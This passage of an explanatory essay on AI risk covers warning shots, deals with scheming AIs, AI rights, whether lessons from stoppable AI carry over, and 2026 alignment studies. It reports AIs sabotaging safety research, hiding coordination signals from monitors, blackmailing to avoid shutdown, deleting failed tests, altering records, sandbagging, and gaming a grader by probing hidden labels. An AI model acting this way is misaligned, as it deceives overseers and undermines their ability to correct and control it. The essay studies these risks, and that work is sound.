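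A failed takeover attempt may not be recognizable as one. Some researchers think it quite possible that an AI takeover will succeed without any earlier AI having tried and failed to release a pandemic or stage a coup. Others expect plenty of smaller incidents that look malicious, such as AIs embezzling from their employers or threatening their users. If an AI is stopped early, while it is still copying itself to an outside server, the incident does not obviously differ from an ordinary security breach.

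The incidents of 2026 are of this smaller kind. Besides the Medicare breach, Pueyo's *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All* describes an AI that broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and obtained the results of a test called ExploitGym before the company reacted. Hugging Face first tried to use leading models to respond, but their safeguards against hacking got in the way, so it ran a Chinese model on its own servers. The break-in seems to have been aimed at test results rather than power, so calling it a "dress rehearsal" goes too far. It is better evidence that safeguards against misuse can hinder defenders.

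According to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, the most convincing warning shot would come from an AI that is both clearly misaligned and technically impressive. An AI that sometimes writes insecure code, or talks about escaping when a user pushes it to, would not be enough. The two requirements are hard to meet together, because an AI clumsy enough to get caught often won't look dangerous, and a more skilled one may not get caught. When an AI's attempt fails, observers will also find it hard to tell whether its chance of success was one in four or one in a million.

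People can also explain a warning away in other ways. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI recalls that around 2010 people sometimes said the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. AIs have since done both in tests. *The Lemoine Effect*, from the same supplement, concedes that these AIs were weak and that nobody knows whether they were really plotting or only role-playing a rogue AI. It concludes that a warning would have to be much more blatant to have a major effect. The title refers to Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who declared in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient. False alarms like that one make later alarms easier to dismiss.

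A blatant warning doesn't guarantee a response either. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* compares AI to industrial accidents, where investigators usually find a long series of earlier warnings. Each time, nothing terrible happened straight away, so people who had reasons to carry on concluded that the problem was harmless. Sociologists call this the *normalisation of deviance*. AI companies have very strong reasons to carry on. Even COVID-19 probably hasn't convinced most sceptics that a pandemic could end civilisation.

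Disclosures about models' behaviour helped prompt Anthropic to raise its risk estimate, so MIRI's supplement overstates the case when it claims that the world has done nothing. But that response falls far short of the halt to development that MIRI wants. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* attributes much of the reluctance to act to the gap between the small harms AI has caused so far and the enormous ones that people predict. An incident large enough to close that gap might kill a great many people.

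Warning shots are therefore worth preparing for, but unwise to rely on. According to *Preparing for a warning shot*, almost nobody is working on how to respond to one, especially one that is ambiguous. Companies and governments could decide beforehand what evidence would make them pause, who would examine it, and what records they would need to tell a plot from a malfunction. Those questions would be much harder to settle in the week after an attack, with a rival about to release a new model.

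### Paying a misaligned AI to cooperate

We learn nothing from warning shots about AIs that keep their aims hidden until someone replaces them. *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying such AIs to disclose their aims.

The post tells an invented story in which, in March 2028, an AI called CoCo-Q has automated software engineering at a leading company. CoCo-Q would like to rule the world but knows that it can't, so it mostly does its job and quietly sabotages safety research where people can't easily check. In December the company deploys CoCo-R, which can do all of the company's AI research and eventually takes over. Nobody finds out that CoCo-Q was misaligned. A deal with CoCo-Q might have prevented the takeover.

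CoCo-Q could offer to demonstrate that it is misaligned, for example by showing that it can reason without its monitors noticing. It could also offer to stop its sabotage, report security flaws, and reveal any secret signals its copies use to coordinate when they monitor one another. In return, the company would donate to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The AI might spend the money on computing time to think about what it values, give it to a cause such as animal welfare, or invest it, as long as the use wasn't harmful.

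The timing model gives a rough estimate of how much people would have to offer an AI to give up on a takeover. With λ at 0.5, the plan to take over is worth about 13 percent of a certain win today, so an AI whose satisfaction rises in proportion to its resources should accept any offer worth more than that. With λ at 0.1, the threshold is 34 percent. Both figures double if the AI thinks there's only an even chance that people will deliver what they promised. An AI that expects its developer to replace it soon would accept less.

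Many AIs might settle for far less. Suppose an AI's satisfaction rises with the square root of its resources, so 1 percent of all resources gives it 10 percent of the satisfaction that all of them would. It would accept about 1.7 percent of the resources with λ at 0.5, and about 11 percent with λ at 0.1, assuming it trusted the offer. An AI that wants a comfortable existence for itself might accept even less.

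Redwood Research concentrates on AIs with at most about a 1 percent chance of ending up with significant control of the future. Even an AI that wants as much as it can get might accept a deal at those odds. Suppose its help would cut the risk of takeover by its successors from 30 to 20 percent, and people offer it 2 percent of the future's resources if they stay in control. The AI's expected share would rise from 1 percent to 1.6 percent (80 percent of 2), and people's would rise from 70 percent to about 78. The deal also gives the AI a stake in humans staying in charge.

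The offer becomes less attractive to the AI as its chance of taking over rises. An AI that wants unlimited resources and has a 90 percent chance of taking over would want nearly everything in return. Redwood Research guesses that an AI's prospects improve drastically once it can fully automate AI research. That would leave a fairly short period in which the AI is capable enough to offer much but would still accept little in return.

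### Making promises an AI could believe

Two sides that would both lose by fighting can still fail to agree. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that two common causes of war, poor information and promises neither side can trust, are especially likely between people and AIs. People struggle to measure what AIs can do or understand how they work internally, and AIs may have reasons to hide their abilities. Mohseni (2026) shows in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, even an aligned AI may gain by appearing weaker, provided it values continuing to run and is unlikely to get caught.

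In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests, as a reason for optimism, that AIs may be much better than people at proving their intentions. For example, an AI could let the other side inspect a copy of it. This would help more in a dispute between two advanced AIs than in one between an AI and its developer, because the developer already has a copy of the AI but has trouble understanding it.

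Making human promises credible to the AI may be the harder part. An AI that admits to scheming gives up its only secret, and its developer could then retrain it without giving it anything in return. The AI may not remember the conversation, though the people involved will. Redwood Research therefore suggests paying for the admission itself. It also suggests that companies build a record of promptly honouring small deals, and set up the foundation soon so that future AIs read about it in their training data. With a foundation, an AI would have to trust trustees chosen for the purpose instead of a company under commercial pressure.

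Honesty in other dealings would also make an offer more believable. Researchers often lie to AIs in tests, and some train them on documents full of invented facts. An AI that knows this has good reason to think an offer of payment is another test. Redwood Research proposes a marker that only the company can insert into a conversation, with a rule against lying in anything that follows it. The AI would have little reason to trust the marker if it found out that the company had broken the rule even once.

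People also need to know that the AI has kept its side of the deal. They could check a reported security flaw at once, but not whether the AI had stopped sabotaging research. Much of the payment could therefore wait until people have better tools for reading an AI's motives and can review stored records of what it did. This works only if the AI is willing to wait for its reward.

An AI might also make a deal in one conversation and not act on it in the next million. The company could train it on documents about the agreement, but nobody knows how reliably that would work. Other AIs might ask for a deal only because they had read about such deals, even though they had no sabotage to stop and nothing to reveal. Rewarding only results that people can check would screen out most of these requests.

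Making deals with AIs seems worth testing on current models, since trying it takes little effort compared with the harm it might prevent. It can't be the main defence, because it works only on AIs that want something people can give, believe people will give it, and remember having agreed.

### The case for AI rights

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want the law to make bargains with AIs routine. Their subject is "moderate-power" AI, which could evade or end human control but would run a real risk in an all-out conflict. This is close to the upper part of the middle regime. They argue that under present law, where an AI is its owner's property, both sides are in a game like this:

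| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

"Attack" includes shutting down or retraining an AI as well as trying to overthrow humanity. Each side does better by attacking, whether the other attacks (1,000 instead of 0) or not (5,000 instead of 3,000). Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Threats of punishment don't help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

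With these numbers, a right not to be shut down could solve the problem. If the law made humans who exploit an obedient AI leave it 1,500, the AI would do better by obeying than by fighting for 1,000, and humans would keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they get by leaving it alone. But if exploiting an obedient AI were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer would work, because the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave humans with less than 3,000. Such a right is also hard to believe in, because humans would gain by withdrawing it later, especially if they feared that AIs were getting stronger.

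Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations can. An AI could then, for example, develop a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Nobody could enforce a contract not to destroy humanity, because a breach would leave no court to hear the case. But courts can enforce millions of small contracts. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

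The calculation leaves out the risk that trade will end. Salib and Goldstein suggest in a footnote that discounting future gains would generally just mean more rounds, but that holds only if the discount is small. If every trade has the same chance r of being the last, the expected total is 3/r, however long the two sides are willing to go on. That total exceeds 5,000 only if r is below 0.06 percent. With one trade a day, an AI whose λ is 0.1 can expect about 11,000 from trade and should keep the peace, while an AI whose λ is 0.5 can expect only about 2,200 and should attack. The payoffs are arbitrary, and bigger trades would change the answer, but trade could make AIs peaceful only if rights had already made them fairly secure.

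Even then, peace and war are both stable outcomes, because each side will attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein think that granting AIs rights before they are dangerous would show that humans mean to cooperate, because humans would be giving something up. They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. In one randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This is encouraging, but it may not apply to AIs that can copy themselves and do all the work humans do.

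### What happens when AIs no longer need people

Salib and Goldstein's plan works only if people have something to sell to AIs. They point out that people don't have to be better than AIs at anything to do this. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour still saves money by paying an accountant $300, because her half hour is worth $500. In the same way, an AI that is short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its servers and keep the chips for work it values more. But if the AI is short of energy, people compete with it for energy just by staying alive, and Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would do better to let them starve.

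Mohseni makes the most detailed case that trade won't protect people for long. In his model, an AI that doesn't care about people will leave them no more than their cooperation adds to its output, unless they can hurt it. If it could produce 70 percent as much without them, it would give up at most 30 percent of the world's resources to keep them working. If people need 10 percent to live as well as they did before AI, a deal could give them that. Once the AI could produce 95 percent as much alone, it would offer at most 5 percent, which is too little. An AI in a strong bargaining position might offer less than the maximum even while it needed people. People who can do the same work would also undercut one another, so most of the gains would go to whoever controlled something the AI couldn't get elsewhere, such as advanced chips.

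Human threats can make up some of the difference. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs took over, which would hurt AIs more than people. Mohseni agrees that such threats count, but expects them to weaken relative to what AIs can produce. He assumes, but doesn't show, that AIs will need people less as they improve. He also accepts that an AI that doesn't need people may leave them alone if it doesn't want their land, energy or materials. His argument leaves room for trade in the middle regime, and is strongest against the hope that trade could replace alignment afterwards.

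Rights might also help an AI become strong enough to stop trading. Salib and Goldstein reply that a moderately powerful AI without rights would almost certainly attack, so rights can hardly make conflict more likely and can only delay it, at the risk of making it worse. The timing model casts doubt on the claim that an attack is almost certain, since more than half of misaligned AIs never get to act when λ is 0.5. If rights protected such an AI from replacement and cut λ to 0.1, but it still wanted to take over, its chance of winning would rise from 13 to 34 percent.

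To limit this danger, Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. They would also ban AIs from buying weapons or political influence, with penalties based on how much a violation helps an AI escape control rather than on the damage it has done so far. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of company for AIs called an "A-corp", adds that misaligned AIs will seek resources anyway, but that courts can watch and confiscate the money if they do so through registered companies. That would work best on AIs that keep most of their wealth where courts can see it, and a scheming AI would have a strong incentive to hide its wealth.

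Some experts also fear that giving AIs rights would outlaw an off-switch. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that human rights often conflict, and that courts have decades of practice in balancing them. An AI could have a right to fair treatment that gives way when the AI becomes dangerous. But an AI that is already breaking into other computers could keep doing so during a hearing, so the law would have to allow an immediate shutdown and hold the hearing afterward.

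Salib and Goldstein think that granting AIs rights too early is safer than granting them too late. They expect that if AIs tried to take over and failed, people would unite and withdraw the rights. That is plausible after an attack that kills thousands, but less plausible after an ambiguous one. AIs with property and contracts would have business partners who would lose a lot if the rights were withdrawn, and those partners would be among the first to offer an innocent explanation.

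## Whether lessons from stoppable AI hold for unstoppable AI

Deals, warning shots and studies of weak schemers could teach people something about making AI safe, but only about AIs that people can still stop. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that these lessons will probably fail when people most need them. They divide the future into *Before*, when AI can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals, and *After*, when it could kill everyone if it preferred to. Most of the middle regime falls in Before, although an AI near the upper edge might have a fair chance of winning.

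Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Before, people survive an AI's failures and can learn from them. After, a bad enough failure leaves nobody to learn anything.
2. People can therefore test safety methods only Before, but need them to work After.
3. The two situations differ in a way no test can fully copy, because After, the AI has a real option of taking over and knows it.
4. Methods for managing a complicated system often fail when conditions change fundamentally, unless the people using them understand the system very well.
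5. Nobody understands AI that well.
6. **Therefore** methods that worked on every earlier AI will probably fail on the first one that could kill everyone.

Thoughtful critics mostly accept the first three premises. They doubt that the other two justify the word "probably" in the conclusion.

### Bob, the mock dictator

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, illustrates the third premise with a co-worker called Bob. Suppose you are thinking of making Bob dictator of your country. To find out whether he would abuse his power, you first make him mock dictator of your town, and he behaves well. But the townspeople are watching him, and they could beat him up or deny him the bigger job. As a real dictator, he could order the army to intimidate parliament, which was never an option in the town. His good behavior in the trial is therefore only weak evidence that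 he would be safe as a real dictator, though bad behavior could have been enough to reject him.

Developers might try to get around this by tricking an AI into thinking it could take over and training it not to. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on AIs dumb enough to fool, and that an AI hearing about a weapon is very different from an AI building one and knowing exactly how it works. Developers with a good theory of how the AI thinks could instead try to induce the mental state that a real opportunity would cause. But nobody would have tested that theory under the conditions that matter, and the AI's mind might change a great deal on its way to superintelligence. Others suggest having several superintelligences police one another, but people would get only one attempt at that too.

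Yudkowsky and Soares accept that researchers will collect a lot of evidence Before. They compare it to the evidence for Newtonian mechanics, which made accurate predictions for centuries but fails near the speed of light. The only signs of a problem were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. They imagine aliens who will make Earth rich if it completes an interstellar delivery and destroy it if it fails. A regulator would have to turn down scientists who had a great deal of evidence, because they couldn't explain the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

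The example shows that a well-tested theory can fail in new conditions, but not how often this happens. Newtonian mechanics was also good enough to get astronauts to the Moon, on a journey nobody could fully rehearse. Whether a lesson carries over depends on how much, and in what ways, the new conditions differ from the old ones.

### The growing dragon

Collier thinks the claim that humanity gets one shot depends on a fast takeoff, and that continuous progress would give people several. Yudkowsky disagreed in the 2025 thread on *The Problem*, using the analogy of a dragon being raised in a city, which will be able to eat everyone there once it grows up. However much its keepers learn from the baby dragon, their methods have to work on the adult the first time, whether it takes a day or a decade to mature. He argued that having a hundred dragons with different owners and growth rates wouldn't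 help either, because nobody would have tested a plan for controlling a hundred adult dragons on a hundred adult dragons before.

Slow progress shrinks the gap between the AI that safety measures are tested on and the AI they must eventually control, but doesn't close it. If AI takes a decade to become unstoppable, developers can test their methods on a system from a week before that point. That system would be very similar to the unstoppable one in size, disposition and intelligence. The main remaining difference is that the later system could defeat attempts to stop it.

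Shlegeris asked why that difference should matter so much. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, even if nobody has tested it there. He thought that having to use a method in conditions where it can't be tested is not much of an argument against it until someone explains how those conditions would affect it. He agreed that the ability to take over could matter a lot if the AIs are working against people, because a hostile AI has reason to hide a problem until hiding it no longer matters. If the AIs aren't hostile, he saw much less reason to expect things to go wrong when they become able to take over. So he would try to make sure that AIs aren't hostile by then, rather than trust his methods to hold against hostile ones.

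This is the best reply to the dragon story, but people would still need to know whether an AI is hostile, and a hostile AI would try to hide that. The reply works best if AIs start scheming either long before or long after they become able to take over.

Yudkowsky answered that current methods were already failing. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was deleting tests its code had failed, and nobody had halted AI development pending a fix. Shlegeris thought this a poor example of a surprise, since researchers had predicted for years that AIs would cheat for reward. He would worry more if each tenfold increase in effective computing power kept producing really strange behaviour that researchers couldn't then find in weaker models. His examples of strange behaviour were *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general, and *subliminal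 learning*, in which a model picks up another's traits from seemingly unrelated text. He thought researchers could have discovered most such phenomena in much weaker models.

Yudkowsky replied that what people could have discovered is irrelevant, because they die if they miss one key truth. Both could be right, because by this point they were answering different questions. Shlegeris was arguing that careful people could learn what they need from gradual progress, and he said that real companies would probably be "wildly more reckless". Yudkowsky was predicting what real companies would do.

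### When a third of the solutions fail

Yudkowsky also gave a numerical example in which two dozen things change between the AIs whose failures people can survive and the AIs whose failures they can't. Twelve of the changes show early signs, which researchers notice. Researchers anticipate another six and deliberately recreate them in experiments. Nobody foresees the last six. When those occur, two thirds of the solutions that researchers have tested still work but one third fail, which Yudkowsky concluded would be fatal.

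Another commenter objected that two thirds should be plenty if the solutions back one another up. The answer depends on how the solutions combine. Suppose there are five, and each has a 2/3 chance of surviving the unforeseen changes, independently of the others. If each one deals with a different deadly problem, people need all five to work, and the chance of that is

(2/3)⁵ = 32/243, or about 13 percent.

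If all five deal with the same problem, one is enough. People are then in trouble only if every solution fails, so the chance of success is

1 − (1/3)⁵ = 242/243, or about 99.6 percent.

Yudkowsky's verdict fits the first case. The commenter had something like the second in mind, and gave the example of several monitors reading an AI's thoughts, where any one monitor could prompt people to shut the AI down.

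The second figure is fragile because it assumes that the solutions fail independently. Five monitors built from similar models might all miss the same trick, and an AI that had learned to hide its aims might get past monitoring, testing and interviews together. Suppose there is a one in five chance that something defeats all five solutions at once. For each solution to keep its overall 2/3 chance of working, it must have a 5/6 chance of working otherwise. The chance that at least one works is then 80 percent, and the risk that all five fail rises from 0.4 percent to 20 percent.

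| How the five solutions fail | Chance that all five work | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 13% | 99.6% |
| One in five chance of a shared failure, otherwise independently | 32% | 80% |
| Always together | 67% | 67% |

When safety depends on every solution working, shared failures improve the odds, because solutions that tend to fail together also tend to succeed together. But shared failures remove most of the benefit of having backups. Unlike a storm or a worn part, a hostile AI would look for a weakness that all the defences share, which makes shared failures more likely. Backup monitors help only if people can still act on what the monitors detect.

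The figure of two dozen changes is also open to question. When a commenter asked for examples, Yudkowsky suggested that AIs would become smarter than any individual and then smarter than humanity, that each generation of models would write the next, and that AIs would gain options they never had in training. The commenter thought that if progress were gradual, most of these changes would come one at a time, giving people a chance to adjust after each. Shlegeris added that machine learning doesn't usually have many huge discontinuities. One exception could be the AIs' willingness to join a takeover. If each AI would join only when enough others did, a small change could lead them all to join at once.

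Small risks add up when people take them repeatedly. Shlegeris thought that if researchers had kept reward hacking under control until AIs could roughly replace AI researchers, the same methods would be pretty likely to work for one more tenfold increase in effective computing power. Suppose "pretty likely" means 95 percent. While people can still stop AI, a failure means they have to fix something. Once they can't, the methods would have to work every time, and the chance of that over five tenfold increases is only 77 percent, unless the AIs at each step help make the next one safer.

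### Learning before the critical try

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had identified the central disagreement in 2022, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but thought they could learn from experiments and failures before then. He thought Yudkowsky often conflated having to succeed on the first critical try with being unable to learn beforehand. Researchers can study small-scale versions of alignment failures, and they can set standards they don't yet meet for understanding a model's internals. They can even study in advance how AIs might change their behaviour to look more aligned than they are.

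Christiano also denied that AI would have to make a drastic jump from low intelligence to high. Developers keep training AI as it gets smarter, so the training can keep up. He thought animal breeding was a better comparison than natural selection. If people had bred humans for friendliness, he guessed, the results would quite likely be friendly across the present range of human ability. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, it might not break down until far beyond that range.

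His reply is strong against the idea that early research is useless, though defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares say the book claims only that such research is insufficient. His reply is weaker on the third premise. Continued training can keep up with an AI's intelligence, but developers still can't train the AI by giving it real chances to take over the world and correcting it when it takes one.

Christiano was also gloomier about institutions than about science. In most fields, people fix a problem because their product doesn't work until they do. Companies will probably be able to build valuable AI without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it before it is too late. He thought this made the institutional problem "vastly harder" but had less effect on the scientific one.

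Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who worked on alignment at OpenAI, put more weight on what people would see along the way. In a discussion of the book on LessWrong, he argued that there would be many generations of Bobs rather than one, each more capable and more trusted than the last. They would start with short coding tasks and move on to the work of an intern, a junior employee and a manager of other Bobs. One might become the real mayor of a town and another might run a province. For Yudkowsky and Soares's story to come true, all of them would have to seem perfectly helpful until the day they could rule the world, hiding their intentions every time while still making mistakes at everything else.

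Barak found this very unlikely. He expected that any tendency to act covertly would change gradually from one model to the next, so people would see it cause harm in the real world long before it could kill everyone. He also doubted that an alignment method would work one day and fail completely after a single 16-hour training run, as happens in the book's story about Sable. He accepted that today's lessons might not carry over if superintelligence needed completely different methods from current AI, but thought superintelligence would then also be further away.

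The strongest answer was that seeing many failures doesn't help if people miss the last one. Suppose developers catch scheming in ten successive models and improve their monitoring each time. The monitoring still isn't really tested until an AI can take over, and if it fails then, nobody can improve it and try again. It might miss, for example, a brief thought in which an AI decides not to think about takeover yet. Others doubted that people would learn even from the failures they did see. One said that people already see growing failures and only patch the symptoms. Another warned that researchers who focus on reducing a measured failure rate to zero may mistake this for progress on the underlying problem.

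Barak accepted that people might explain the failures away, but said that humanity would then have had many shots and missed them all. Having many shots rather than one matters because better institutions could save people even if their first methods were bad. It also means that Barak's optimism depends on companies taking warnings seriously, and their record on that is mixed.

### Knowing that the opportunity is real

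Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, restated Yudkowsky's point in a form that Shlegeris's objection answers less easily. Every new situation differs somewhat from past tests, so the question is whether the differences matter. Crash tests are good evidence about a new car because the cars on the road are nearly exact copies of the ones tested. Satellites are harder to test because engineers can put the parts in a vacuum chamber but can't remove gravity or wait to see what breaks after four years. Many satellites fail, and many others work the first time.

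AI is different because a superintelligence would know whether its opportunity to take over was real. Kokotajlo compared the problem to launching a satellite whose test mode and launch mode run substantially different code. The engineers can test it only in test mode and launch it only in launch mode, so they could fix every bug they found and still not know what would happen at launch.

One of two solutions Kokotajlo considered is to build fake opportunities so convincing that the AI can't tell them from real ones. He thought this would work if people could do it, but that they probably couldn't for a superintelligence. Shlegeris answered that they could do it for weaker AIs and improve their methods on those. That would help, but what they learned might not hold for an AI that can see through the trick.

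The other hope is that AIs will get real but poor opportunities before they get good ones. An AI with a 1 percent chance of taking over might try, fail and reveal itself. Unlike a fake opportunity, this is a real test, and the upper part of the middle regime could contain many such tests. But an AI that declines a 1 percent chance may be waiting for a better one. Developers might also respond to each failed attempt by training AIs not to act when the odds are poor, which would make the AIs more patient but no friendlier. Kokotajlo thought this hope was worse than the first.

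### How alignment training carried over in 2026

No experiment can include a real chance to take over the world, but researchers can measure whether good behaviour learned in one situation carries over to another. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) used fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can reach its goal by doing something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Most of the experiments used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 22 percent of these cases.

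The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas very similar to those in the test, which reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15 percent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1 percent. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits.

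Training worked better with quite different examples, in which a person asks for advice on their own ethical dilemma and the AI only has to give a thoughtful answer. This training also cut misbehaviour in the test to about 1 percent, with 28 times less data, and the model did better in the broader audit. In another experiment, Kutasov's team trained a model on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should act and why. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. The benefits of training on the constitution documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour.

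These results support Christiano's view that people can learn a good deal about alignment in advance, because the model applied a lesson from conversations in the very different situation of acting as an agent. But they also show how easily a developer who looks only at the blackmail test could think the problem is solved. Anthropic had trained a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. In situations very different from that training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

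Models can also generalise differently from the same training examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents about the values they should have, then trained them on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on the same examples could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been given first. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes related work by Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that documents about misaligned AI made models behave worse. If examples of good behaviour don't determine a model's values by themselves, watching it behave well in similar cases can't fully reveal those values.

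In the summer of 2026, after progress on the blackmail tests, Anthropic reported new failures in simulated workplaces. Agents altered records, hid a change to a program, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person who was acting on their behalf. Researchers saw these failures while they were still harmless, as Barak expected, but fixing one set of failures hadn't prevented the next, as Yudkowsky expected.

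### Models that try to please the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's o3 model, found a more specific reason why good behaviour might not last. During reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* scores a model's work. The model may learn *reward-seeking*, which means doing whatever it believes the grader will reward instead of what its developers intended. As long as the grader rewards the right things, a reward-seeker behaves exactly like an aligned model.

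To tell them apart, the researchers gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs by training them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, but that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task in which they had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work. A model that cared only about what its developers wanted would keep the promise more often if it had learned that the leadership preferred honesty.

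The researchers tested o3 at two points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later model's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it thought would score well. In 14 other coding tests, the grader and another party disagreed about trivial matters such as which quotation marks to use. Over the course of training, the model also came to side more with the grader in these tests, on average, against both users and OpenAI's leadership. It changed comparatively little when the disagreement didn't involve the grader, which suggests it hadn't simply become better at following documents.

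Even a reward-seeker that isn't a schemer and doesn't want power may behave well only while there is a grader whose approval it can get, and people who have lost control can't guarantee one. Some reward-seekers want high scores only to avoid retraining, and they would have no reason to keep behaving well once nobody could retrain them. This is the kind of answer Shlegeris asked for, with something that changes when AI becomes unstoppable and a reason the change would matter. Further training might not fix the problem if the model only learns what graders want in a few more situations.

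This is limited evidence, because the o3 snapshots had no safety training, unlike released models, and the researchers claim the result only for the kinds of coding task they tested. It is still an encouraging example of early detection. While people could still study reward-seeking safely, the researchers found a way to distinguish two models that would look identical in ordinary tests.

Alignment training also depends heavily on which data is used. Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their training data to find a few that generalized well, and they warn that training directly on a test can make misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. Researchers therefore need a reliable way to tell which data has worked, and they may not have one for the most capable AIs.

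All of this evidence comes from AIs that could not have taken over. Kutasov and colleagues changed the kind of situation the model faced, and Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed about its grader. Neither group could give a model a real opportunity to overpower humanity, or test whether its findings would hold for an AI far more capable than any that exists. Kutasov and colleagues say they lack systematic evidence even on how their methods scale across current models.

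Companies could test the smaller steps more rigorously. Before training each new model, a company could publish a prediction of how well its existing safety methods will work on it, and afterwards publish the result. Years of accurate predictions would be good evidence for Barak's view that these things change gradually. If each generation brought failures that nobody had predicted or could find in earlier models, even Shlegeris would expect more of them. But an AI that was only waiting for a real opportunity could still pass all these tests.

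## Using AI labour to make stronger AI safe

Most plans for using the middle regime depend on getting much of the research needed to make stronger AIs safe from AIs that cannot take over. Human safety researchers are scarce and slow, while a company can run thousands of copies of a capable AI at once. If making superintelligence safe would take today's researchers thirty years and companies will build it in three, they need much more time, much more help, or both.

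### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith describes the problem as a contest between two feedback loops. In the *capability loop*, better AIs do more of the work of developing AI, so the next AIs arrive sooner and are better still. In the *safety loop*, AIs that people can use safely help them handle the risks of stronger AIs. People can then safely use those stronger AIs, which help more.

The safety loop keeps up as long as a developer's best AI never exceeds what the developer can handle safely. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company's best AI is at 60 on the earlier scale from 0 to 100, the company could safely handle one at 70, and both figures rise by one point a month. If AI labour quadruples the pace of capability research and does nothing for safety research, the margin is gone in just over three months. If it also triples the pace of safety research, the margin lasts ten months.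 To keep the margin for good, the company would have to slow capability research to the same three points a month.

So safety research can be slower than capability research if people are willing to restrain capability research. But restraint also leaves the safety loop with weaker AIs. Carlsmith also worries that AIs will become good at capability research long before they are good at safety research, that companies will give safety too few chips and staff, and that useful AIs will arrive too late to help much. The plan could also give companies an excuse to push ahead with dangerous AI.

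### From assistant to researcher

AIs already help safety researchers by writing code and reading other models' reasoning for signs of cheating. People still choose the research questions and interpret the results. The next step is for an AI to run a whole project, and how much people can trust its results depends on how they can check them.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), sorts research by how people judge it. The easiest kind to judge has a score, such as how often a model lies in a fixed test. Ordinary experimental science is harder because people have to decide whether an experiment was good and what it showed, but they have a strong record of doing so. Conceptual research is the hardest. People may only be able to assess a claim that a plan for aligning superintelligence has no fatal flaw by thinking and arguing about it, and philosophers have long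 worked this way without agreeing on much. Carlsmith hopes that AIs can do a great deal of experimental work first, and that this will produce better ways of checking conceptual research.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experiment on a problem of the easiest kind. A weak model labels training examples, often wrongly, and the researcher has to find a way to train a stronger model from those labels. People may one day have the same problem supervising AIs smarter than themselves. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, sharing their findings, reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

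The researchers kept the correct labels on a separate server, which scored the agents' answers, but the agents got around this in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. One was to change a single answer, resubmit, and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see if it worked, so they didn't need the weak teacher.

The best method carried over to new sets of maths and coding problems, while a second method worked on maths but failed on coding. When the team tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The human baseline was also modest, since the two researchers only tuned existing methods. The 0.97 is good evidence that agents can search for methods quickly and cheaply, but much weaker evidence that they found a general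 way to supervise smarter AIs.

### Fixing known faults

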